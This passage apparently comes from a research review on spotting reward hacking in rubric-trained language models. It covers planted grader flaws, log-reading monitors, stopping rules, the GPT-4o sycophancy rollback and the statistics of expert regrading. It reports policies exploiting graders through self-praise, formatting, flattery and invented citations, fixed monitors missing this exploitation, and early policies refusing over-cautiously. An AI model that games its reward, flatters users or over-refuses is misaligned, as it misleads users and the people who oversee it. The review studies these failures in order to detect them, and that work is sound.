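| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | No alarm |
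| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | No alarm |

The choice of thresholds moved the onset by at most 11 steps in the tone run, but by 142 steps in the layout run, from step 301 to step 443. The layout spread slowly, probably because it is hard for a small model to produce. When the team asked Qwen3-4B directly for the planted layout, it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. When a change is this gradual, the onset step depends largely on the thresholds chosen, so a developer would do better to keep several checkpoints from across the whole range.

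The size of the flaw also affected when onset came. In the HealthBench run with planted words, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Shortcuts that good answers already tended to contain also appeared earlier. Self-praise, which was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, took more than 450 steps to take hold on either dataset. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it suggests watching early in a run for ordinary habits of good answers, such as polite closings.

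Onset in CHERRL doesn't identify the best checkpoint, because neither signal requires the clean score to fall. Training with the clean judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The self-praise run finished at 36.1, well below the untrained model, but the runs with planted words and tone finished at 44.4 and 43.2. Those two runs lost most of their potential gain to exploitation but still finished slightly above where they began.

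Human checks support parts of this design. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers for the planted shortcuts without knowing which training step each came from, and they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.897). This shows that people can recognize the shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the answers had become worse. Two authors also scored answers from 24 training steps with the clean judge's rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. An error of that size doesn't affect the gap, because the clean score cancels out, but it could hide a small decline in quality.

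In two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and the two scores stayed close. The team thinks these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available. A flawed grader therefore doesn't always cause a decline within a run, which is a reason not to stop every run on a fixed schedule.

### Finding the onset in training logs

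The log-reading agent in the table is a language model with tools for searching and analysing a run's records. It sees each step's prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy rewards, but not the clean score or the planted feature. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it spread.

Its best version was off by 120 steps in total over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the layout run, where its answer still fell within the range of plausible onsets. Its total error was 11 steps when measured from the nearest edge of each range. The same model, working as a general coding agent without the specialized tools, was off by 198 steps. A run cost about $0.05 to analyse.

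The fixed monitor used the same model but read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three HealthBench runs and was off by a total of 217 steps on the other three. Adding the proxy rewards did not reduce the misses and made its errors larger. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single answer, and a reader would suspect it only after seeing that it was rare at step 50 and common at step 150.

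The agent read complete logs, including everything after the onset, so the test shows that it can help choose a checkpoint to return to, but not that it would have raised the alarm in time. The team also scored the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation and left out the two healthy settings, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Other detectors did raise alarms too early. For example, a coding agent running on Claude Haiku placed the onset of the planted shortcut, self-praise on HealthBench, at step 158, about 300 steps too soon, because answers were getting longer.

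### Stopping after two declines

CHERRL tests whether a detector can find the onset, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether a rule stops the right runs. They designed *EvalStop* for cloud platforms where many customers fine-tune models on shared processors. The platform evaluates each job at intervals on a measure separate from its training reward. If the score falls k times in a row, the platform ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives the processors to someone else. The default for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is k = 2.

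The team tested the rule in a simulator with 200 jobs, repeated with five random seeds. In the main test, 80% were RLHF jobs, and the platform evaluated these after every 15% of the planned run. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, quality rose until the end. The rule received only noisy scores, not the label.

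| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed rule saved the most compute, up to 46.5% of the planned total compared with 9.9% for *EvalStop*. It did so by ending healthy runs, so compute savings alone are not enough to choose a stopping rule.

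A rule that stops every RLHF job has a false-alarm rate of 100% among healthy RLHF jobs. The 64.5% figure makes sense if the denominator also includes the other kinds of fine-tuning job, which this rule never stops. If so, *EvalStop* ended about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs, which is still very few.

Patience made a large difference.

| k | Jobs stopped | Compute spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
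| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 34.5% |

The fixed rule's precision implies that about 91 of the roughly 160 RLHF jobs were exploiting their reward. Setting k = 1 stopped 127 jobs, so at least 36 of those must have been healthy. (One figure caption gives 160 stopped jobs, but the text and the detailed results both give 127.) With k = 3, the rule must have missed more than a third of the exploiting jobs. With k = 4, it almost never stopped a job, probably because a run that peaks late has too few evaluations left for four declines. The best k depends on how many evaluations follow the peak, which a developer can't know beforehand.

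More frequent evaluation increased the rule's savings from 0.7% of planned compute, with scores after every 30% of the run, to 24.1%, with scores after every 5%. The simulated evaluations took one to five minutes each. Expert grading takes far longer, so a developer who relies on it would be closer to the 30% case.

### Why the simulation flatters the rule

Zhang and colleagues built the decline into one group of curves, while every healthy curve rose to the end. Looking for two falling scores in a row was therefore almost guaranteed to separate the two groups. The team says the main missing check is a test on records of real training runs.

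Real runs often level off. Once true quality is flat and each evaluation adds independent noise, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so any three consecutive scores are in descending order one time in six. The chance of at least one pair of consecutive declines is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten. Requiring three consecutive declines (k = 3) lowers the chance over ten evaluations to 23%. Stopping a run that has finished improving does no harm, but the rule can also stop a slowly improving run, which looks much the same when the noise is larger than the gain between evaluations. Evaluating more often makes this worse unless k also rises, because the run improves less between evaluations. Repeated expert checks have the same problem.

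The simulated declines were also large. The smallest was 10 points out of 100, if the scores run from 0 to 1, as they seem to. Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run declined by only about 3 points, while their science run fell by 21.5, which is closer to the simulated declines.

Noise reduced the rule's accuracy steadily. Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in each evaluation score.

| σ | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
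|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

If expert scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 100 answers has an error of about 0.025, and the average of 10 answers has an error of about 0.08. A developer with ten expert-graded answers per checkpoint would thus miss nearly a quarter of the exploiting runs, even in this favourable setting. The simulated errors were also independent from one evaluation to the next. If a stricter physician grades two checkpoints in a row, both scores fall. Zhang and colleagues expect such linked errors to cause more false alarms.

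The rule can miss a large decline because it compares each score with the previous one instead of the best so far. A run with scores of 62, 58, 59, 54, 55 and 50 would lose 12 points without triggering the rule, because the scores never fall twice in a row. The rule also counts any drop, however small. A developer could instead count scores that are more than a set margin below the best, but the simulation did not test that version.

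### Cases labelled by people

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) checked their alarms against people's judgments in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They fine-tuned language models on four tasks and sampled outputs at ten checkpoints. The judge, either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B, gave overall scores instead of marking rubric criteria. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs.

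The Evaluator Stress Test rewrites an answer in two ways and has the judge score it again. Some rewrites change the format and keep the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. Others change the content and keep the format. If $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_c$ are the average losses in score from the two kinds of rewrite, the test computes

$$S = \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f + \Delta_c}$$

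Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, S is the loss from reformatting divided by the combined loss from reformatting and content changes. The paper flags an answer when S exceeds 0.6. In one of its examples, a good summary lost 0.08 from reformatting and 0.15 from content changes, so S was 0.35. Another answer lost 0.31 from reformatting and gained 0.12 from content changes. That gives 1.6, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper states for S but clearly above the threshold.

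A second detector tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. It raises an alarm when the drop in correlation is more than two standard deviations above the average for the run's early checkpoints. In the summarization runs, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. A third detector checks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The complete system combines all three detectors.

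Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%. These rates apply to individual outputs, not to decisions about whole runs. They are much lower than the rates in the *EvalStop* simulation, but they are more informative about what a developer would face because they come from people's verdicts on real model outputs.

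The reported warning time is harder to accept because some alarms came before the baseline was complete. The protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for measuring the baseline, but the correlation alarms in the summarization runs came at checkpoints 3 and 4. Alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the model's outputs less than half the time, which would give a developer time to act. If alarms could start only at checkpoint 6, a lead of three checkpoints would shrink to one or none. Tracking the correlation also requires new human scores at each checkpoint, which is the work that early warning should reduce.

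The detectors failed differently from one another, which is the most useful result for designing a stopping rule. The team built 150 cases each of confident false claims, flattery of the user, and invented citations.

| Type of exploit | Caught by rewriting test | Caught by correlation | Caught by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
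| Flattery | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Rewriting an answer rarely exposes a false claim, because the claim stays false in any format. A rule that required both the rewriting test and the correlation alarm before stopping could therefore catch at most 14.2% of the confident false claims. Requiring two signals works in CHERRL because the team knows the shortcut and both signals track it. When the exploit is unknown, letting either signal trigger an expert regrade is safer, with the experts then deciding whether to stop.

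Another possible response to an alarm is to change the reward and keep training. In a separate test, the team did this after each alarm, for example by cutting the scores of exploitative answers by 20%. People's preference for the model's outputs rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

### Warnings for individual prompts

A decline on some prompts can disappear in an average over all of them. Abahana (2026) studied this in *When RLHF Fails*, using policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A learned reward model and a Claude judge, but no people, scored each prompt's answers at successive checkpoints. Abahana counted a change between checkpoints as exploitation if the learned reward rose while the judge's score fell.

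Of 1,920 such changes, 127 (6.6%) met the definition. In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no exploitation at any checkpoint even though individual prompts did. In one interval of the most aggressive run, the judge's average score rose while 18.8% of prompts showed exploitation. A developer who pays for expert grades should therefore keep the result for each prompt.

The definition counts even very small changes. When Abahana ignored changes of less than 0.1, the number of exploiting intervals between checkpoint averages fell from four to zero, while the count for individual prompts fell only from 127 to 105. A rule triggered by any decline in an average would therefore have responded to differences that may not be meaningful.

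He then trained a simple statistical model to predict exploitation from measurements taken before each change, including the current scores, answer length and repetition. Given one change that turned out to be exploitation and one that did not, the model ranked the exploitation higher 82% of the time. It was much weaker as an alarm, with 78.9% recall but only 16.7% precision. In a test set of about 576 changes, those rates correspond to catching 30 of 38 cases and raising 150 false alarms.

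Even that result may be optimistic. The training and test sets shared prompts and training runs, so the model could have learned which prompts tend to go wrong. The strongest predictor was a high score from the Claude judge before the change. Each answer had only one noisy score, so an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one even if quality stays the same, and the definition of exploitation would include some of those drops.

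The predictor's precision was 16.7%, too low for deciding when to halt a run. Abahana recommends using it to choose which prompts and checkpoints people should review. In his test, it flagged about 31% of the changes, and these included 79% of the exploitation. If that held on new prompts, experts could find most of the failures by grading less than a third of the answers.

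## Human judgments in decisions about real checkpoints

People compared successive policies for years before developers began training on rubrics. Most of these comparisons were research into how human preference changes during training, and few decided which model a company shipped. The best-documented release decision is from April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o after giving good test results more weight than the doubts of expert testers.

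### Summaries under increasing optimization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries hired labelers would choose as better, then used PPO to train a policy on the reward model's score. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained several policies against an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

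Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, their preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, until its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. In that range, a developer who picked the policy with the highest reward would probably have picked one of the worst.

These were separate policies, not checkpoints from one run. They are a good substitute for checkpoints only if a lighter penalty has the same effect as longer training, which Gao and colleagues later found to be the case in simulation. The experiment was also a study of the reward model, not a way of choosing a policy to release.

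The labelers were not experts, and in earlier work labelers had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgments. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A developer who wants to replace experts with cheaper labelers should first measure how often the labelers agree with experts and how often experts agree with one another.

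An automatic score also agreed less with the labelers as the policy improved. ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised models' summaries. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned reward models still agreed on 62%. The team had not trained this policy on ROUGE, so exploitation can't explain the drop. Better summaries may differ in ways that shared wording doesn't capture.

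### Snapshots of a single run

The Anthropic team behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* came closer to a checkpoint regrade. They saved snapshots of 52-billion-parameter policies during training and had crowdworkers compare the snapshots' answers for helpfulness. The reward came from a preference model, whose scores also predict how often people will prefer one answer to another:

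$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. This makes the proxy reward directly comparable with human choices. Suppose a snapshot's answers score 2 points higher than the initial model's. By the formula, people should prefer them 88% of the time. If people prefer them only 70% of the time, the real gain on the same scale is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, less than half of what the preference model claims.

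In the team's study, crowdworkers judged that the policies improved significantly during training, but their ratings didn't match the preference model's predictions. This mismatch alone doesn't show whether people preferred each new snapshot to the last.

Human comparisons of snapshots were slow and expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper check. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. One model supplied the training reward, and the other only scored the results. Their scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one. A developer can get this warning without paying for new labels, but each preference model learns from only half the data. The team also cautioned that both models could have the same weaknesses. For example, if crowdworkers tend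 to prefer confident answers, both models will learn that preference.

The team's final preference model also predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately as answers improved. Its accuracy was 74% on data mostly from the earliest models, 70% on data from models that picked their best answer out of several, and 67% on data from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team attributed the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart, but still expected further training on such data to help. They retrained both the preference models and the policies roughly once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained partly on these newer answers.

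The team changed its training because many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. These policies had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the preference model's data, but their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The team concluded that it had overtrained on harmlessness and undertrained on helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have limited the overtraining but worsened the undertraining, so the team instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly fixed the behavior.

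*Constitutional AI* (2022) applied the same kind of human check to policies trained partly on AI judgments. An AI model following written principles supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, and people supplied the helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers then rated snapshots from throughout the training runs on both qualities. This is probably the closest early precedent for regrading a rubric-trained policy, although the judges were crowdworkers and compared answers instead of marking them against criteria. They were told to prefer harmless answers that explained the problem over those that evaded the question. Without that instruction, a policy that refused everything could have received a high harmlessness rating. Human scores from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the judges worked from the same instructions.

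### DeepSeek-R1's 400-step limit

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lasted 1,700 steps. The company used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with those rewards "may lead to reward hacking".

The preferences behind the helpfulness reward came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomized. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score and trained the reward model on them. DeepSeek also chose pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall, to discourage the reward model from favoring long answers.

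The limit reflects DeepSeek's experience with reward hacking, but it is a fixed number of steps that doesn't adjust to any measured gap between reward and quality. Other teams have little reason to copy the number, since the best stopping point differs between runs.

A fixed limit is still easy to apply, and noisy evaluations can't trigger it by mistake. Training on the vulnerable reward last also lets a developer save a checkpoint at step 1,300 and return to it if the last 400 steps go badly, which keeps the earlier gains in reasoning.

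DeepSeek trained for much longer where it could check answers by rule. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model, for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

DeepSeek also accepted a slightly lower test score to make its model's output more readable. The policy tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company rewarded it for keeping to one.

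### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

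OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the results that the company had before release.

| Check | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts in model behavior | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
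| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | No result |

OpenAI considered withholding the update because the testers had reservations, but launched it because the user results were positive. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, describes more of the selection process, based on interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. The company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. OpenAI was choosing between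 finished candidates rather than checkpoints of one run, but a developer choosing a checkpoint faces the same conflict between user preferences and expert judgment.

This conflict was between two groups of people, the users in the A/B test and the expert testers, who applied different standards. The users' standard resembled one that had helped train the model. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the measures in its A/B tests included the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will score well on both the reward and the tests. The A/B test was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared, just as a regrade is weak evidence when the new grader is closely related to the training grader.

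OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Experts who read only single answers could miss the same problem, so a regrade of a chat model should include long conversations.

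After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and, for some models, an early testing phase that users could join.

### What a binding expert check would have changed

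OpenAI would presumably have delayed HH if the testers' objection had been binding, but the objection may not have been specific enough to block a launch. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. A binding check would have required someone to record it, and that alone might have changed the decision.

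Blocking HH would still have left users with a somewhat sycophantic model. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved at math, science and coding.

If experts compare each checkpoint only with the one before it, they can approve several small increases in flattery one after another. Including an older model in every comparison, or scoring answers against a fixed written standard, would make the accumulated change visible.

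A binding rule also has to state its terms before anyone sees the results. OpenAI's promise gives its testers more influence, but the company did not say how many must object or how serious the problem must be. Without those terms, a team under pressure to launch can decide that a particular objection is not enough to stop the launch.

The case for a veto looks stronger in hindsight because the testers were right this time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and neither account says what the testers thought of the others. If they often felt that a model was slightly off and users were later happy with it, their reservations about HH were weak evidence at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly argues that models that feel strange are common during development, that it can be hard to pin down what is wrong with them,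 and that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of other signals to weigh.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 candidates would cause serious problems after release, and expert testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 good ones. A binding veto would stop 26 launches, 18 of them needlessly. The veto is worth having if a bad release does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as a needless delay. That seems likely for a product that 500 million people use each week, especially if the delay lasts only long enough for more experts to test the specific complaint.

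Developers have more reason to let experts block a release if they can't undo it. OpenAI runs its model on its own servers and could replace it within days, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Rubric-trained models

None of these decisions depended on a rubric grader. A search of research preprints found no report from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer chose among several checkpoints of a rubric-trained policy by having experts regrade them. The search was narrow, and companies may do this without publishing it. In the reports it did find, experts usually checked the rubrics or the grader.

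For *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated rubric criteria without knowing how the criteria had been produced. They considered criteria based on a consensus more clinically relevant than those from a single AI generator. The team evaluated the trained policy on benchmarks and warns that neither the expert ratings nor the benchmark results establish safety for use with patients. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), medical experts selected suitable rubrics for a set of cases, and GPT-4.1 judged that a rubric-writing model's choices were consistent with theirs 92.7% of the time. Two rubrics counted as consistent if they assessed the same aspect of an answer, even if worded differently. Checks like these can't show whether a policy later learns to earn credit without doing what the rubric requires.

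*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) comes closer to an on-policy regrade. A doctor labelled 200 criterion-level cases sampled from the trained medical model's answers. GPT-4.1, the evaluation grader, agreed with these labels more than the 8-billion-parameter training grader did, although the team considered the smaller grader reasonably well aligned. The labels test both graders on the kind of answers training produced, but they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better.

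Some teams that notice exploitation change the reward and train again. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that early policies wrote long, repetitive or circular answers to collect credit for mentioning facts. The team added rubrics for information density and correctness, and describes the correctness rubrics as a "circuit breaker" for the whole evaluation. Retraining with a new reward is reasonable when the flaw is in the rubric, because every checkpoint from the old run was trained on it. The developer still has to choose a checkpoint from the new run, and the policy may exploit different flaws in the new rubrics.

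Human judgments of successive models do appear in reports on consumer products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a conversational model developed between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. The team tracked user engagement in A/B tests, human win rates and reward model performance. Recording all three for every version could expose a conflict like the one over HH, where engagement rose while people who examined the answers closely had doubts. But win rates for a social chatbot measure whether people like its answers. Evaluating a medical or scientific policy would require judges who can tell whether its answers are correct.

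## Measuring divergence with few expert labels

A developer who has experts regrade outputs will usually get only a few hundred verdicts per checkpoint. If experts check 100 independent verdicts and agree with the grader on 88, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12/100}$, or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 82% to 94%. An average of 100 expert scores with a standard deviation of 0.25 is about as uncertain, with a margin of 5 points either side, which is larger than the whole decline in Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run.

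*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and working out the sample size before the evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Suppose agreement falls from 88% to 84% between two checkpoints. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With separate samples of independent verdicts, each checkpoint needs

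$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.24}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}180$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so small falls take many more verdicts to detect. Detecting a fall from 88% to 86% would take about 4,430 verdicts per checkpoint.

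### Many criteria on one response

Even with ten criteria per response, it takes more than 118 responses to get as much information as 1,180 independent verdicts would give, because verdicts on the same response are correlated. If an answer's confident tone misleads the grader on one criterion, it probably misleads the grader on others too.

Correlation between grading errors on the same response multiplies the number of verdicts needed by a factor called the design effect. This factor is 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of criteria per response and c is the correlation.

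| Correlation c | Verdicts needed | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,180 | 118 |
| 0.05 | 1,710 | 171 |
| 0.2 | 3,300 | 330 |
| 1 | 11,800 | 1,180 |

Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was about three times the naive one, so the questions were as informative as about 1,030 independent ones.

A developer can allow for this without estimating c. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and records how much the result varies. In a rubric regrade, each cluster would be a response with all its criteria, or a prompt with all its responses if the sample includes several per prompt.

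### What agreement can reach when experts disagree

HealthBench's validation data provide a benchmark for disagreement between physicians. They contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion, usually two verdicts per pairing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of these pairings. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is just under 0.4.

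Other figures are similar. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, and pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51). *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 3,000 of HealthBench's physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another. However, the answers being graded did not come from a policy trained to satisfy GPT-4.1.

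Disagreement between experts limits how high a grader's measured agreement with them can be. Suppose each expert departs from the consensus at random, on the same share of criteria. If two experts agree 77.5% of the time, each departs from the consensus on about 13% of criteria, so a grader that always matched the consensus would agree with a single expert only about 87% of the time. Requiring at least 88% agreement here would reject even that grader.

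The same noise makes a decline harder to detect. Under this model, a fall from 95% to 91% in agreement with the consensus would appear as a fall from 83% to 80% in agreement with single experts. Detecting it would take about 2,640 independent verdicts per checkpoint. Using the majority verdict of three experts would reduce the number of criteria needed to about 1,150 but raise the total number of verdicts to about 3,460. It is therefore usually better to grade more responses with one expert each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that supports the same conclusion for large budgets, under particular assumptions about comparisons between two answers.

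Two experts should still label a few responses at each checkpoint, because real disagreement between experts is not random. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. If training produces more borderline answers, the grader's agreement with experts will fall even if the grader is no worse. The experts would also agree less with one another, which the developer can detect only by measuring their agreement at the same checkpoint.

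Better test prompts could reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds.

Differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 points in how often a physician marks criteria as met. If four physicians grade one checkpoint and four others grade the next, leniency alone gives the difference in expert score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. More verdicts from the same eight physicians would not reduce it. The same physicians should therefore grade both checkpoints, with the responses shuffled together.

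### Using the same prompts at both checkpoints

Some prompts are harder than others, and a checkpoint can look worse because its sample happened to include more hard ones. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes most of this noise. The developer subtracts one expert score from the other for each prompt and then averages the differences. If scores have standard deviation s at both checkpoints and correlation r between them, the standard error of the average difference is

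$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

When checkpoints are scored on different prompts, r is zero, so scoring them on the same prompts with a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of prompts needed. (Miller's example gives a saving of one third for this correlation, but his formula gives a half.) If s is 0.25, detecting a 3-point fall in expert score with 80% power takes about 1,090 prompts per checkpoint without pairing and about 545 with it.

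Pairing also reduces the number of verdicts needed to detect a change in agreement. Suppose the grader and expert stop agreeing on 10% of criteria between the checkpoints and start agreeing on another 6%. Agreement falls by 4 points, and the developer needs about 780 independent pairs of verdicts to detect the drop, instead of 1,180 unpaired verdicts at each checkpoint.

Pairing can't remove the noise that arises because the policy could have written a different answer to the same prompt. Miller suggests sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores. An automatic grader can easily score the extra answers. For experts, a second answer to an old prompt takes about as much time as an answer to a new one, and the new prompt reduces the noise from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. Experts should therefore judge one answer per prompt unless suitable prompts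 are scarce.

### Grading more of the high-reward outputs

Exploitation is likely to be most common among outputs with high proxy rewards, but a simple random sample may contain few of them. The developer can oversample these outputs and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

Suppose the developer has 5,000 outputs and puts the 500 with the highest proxy reward in one group. Experts grade 125 outputs chosen at random from this group and 125 from the other 4,500. They find overcredit of 30% in the first group and 8% in the second. A plain average over the 250 graded outputs would give 19%, which is far too high because the first group makes up half the sample but only a tenth of all outputs. Weighting each group by its share of the 5,000 outputs gives an estimate of 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2%.

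An equal split gives a precise figure for the high-reward group but makes the overall estimate less precise if errors vary equally in both groups. For the most precise overall estimate, each group's share of the expert sample should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose the high-reward group is 10% of outputs and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.10 in the rest. The products are 0.03 and 0.09, so the high-reward group should get a quarter of the expert grades, about 62 of the 250. The correction works only if the outputs to grade are chosen at random within each group. If someone picks the ones that look suspicious, no weighting can recover the true rate.

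### Prediction-powered inference

An automatic grader can score thousands of outputs, but its average may be biased. An expert average is unbiased but noisy when few outputs have expert grades. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe how it applies to AI judges. In an invented case:

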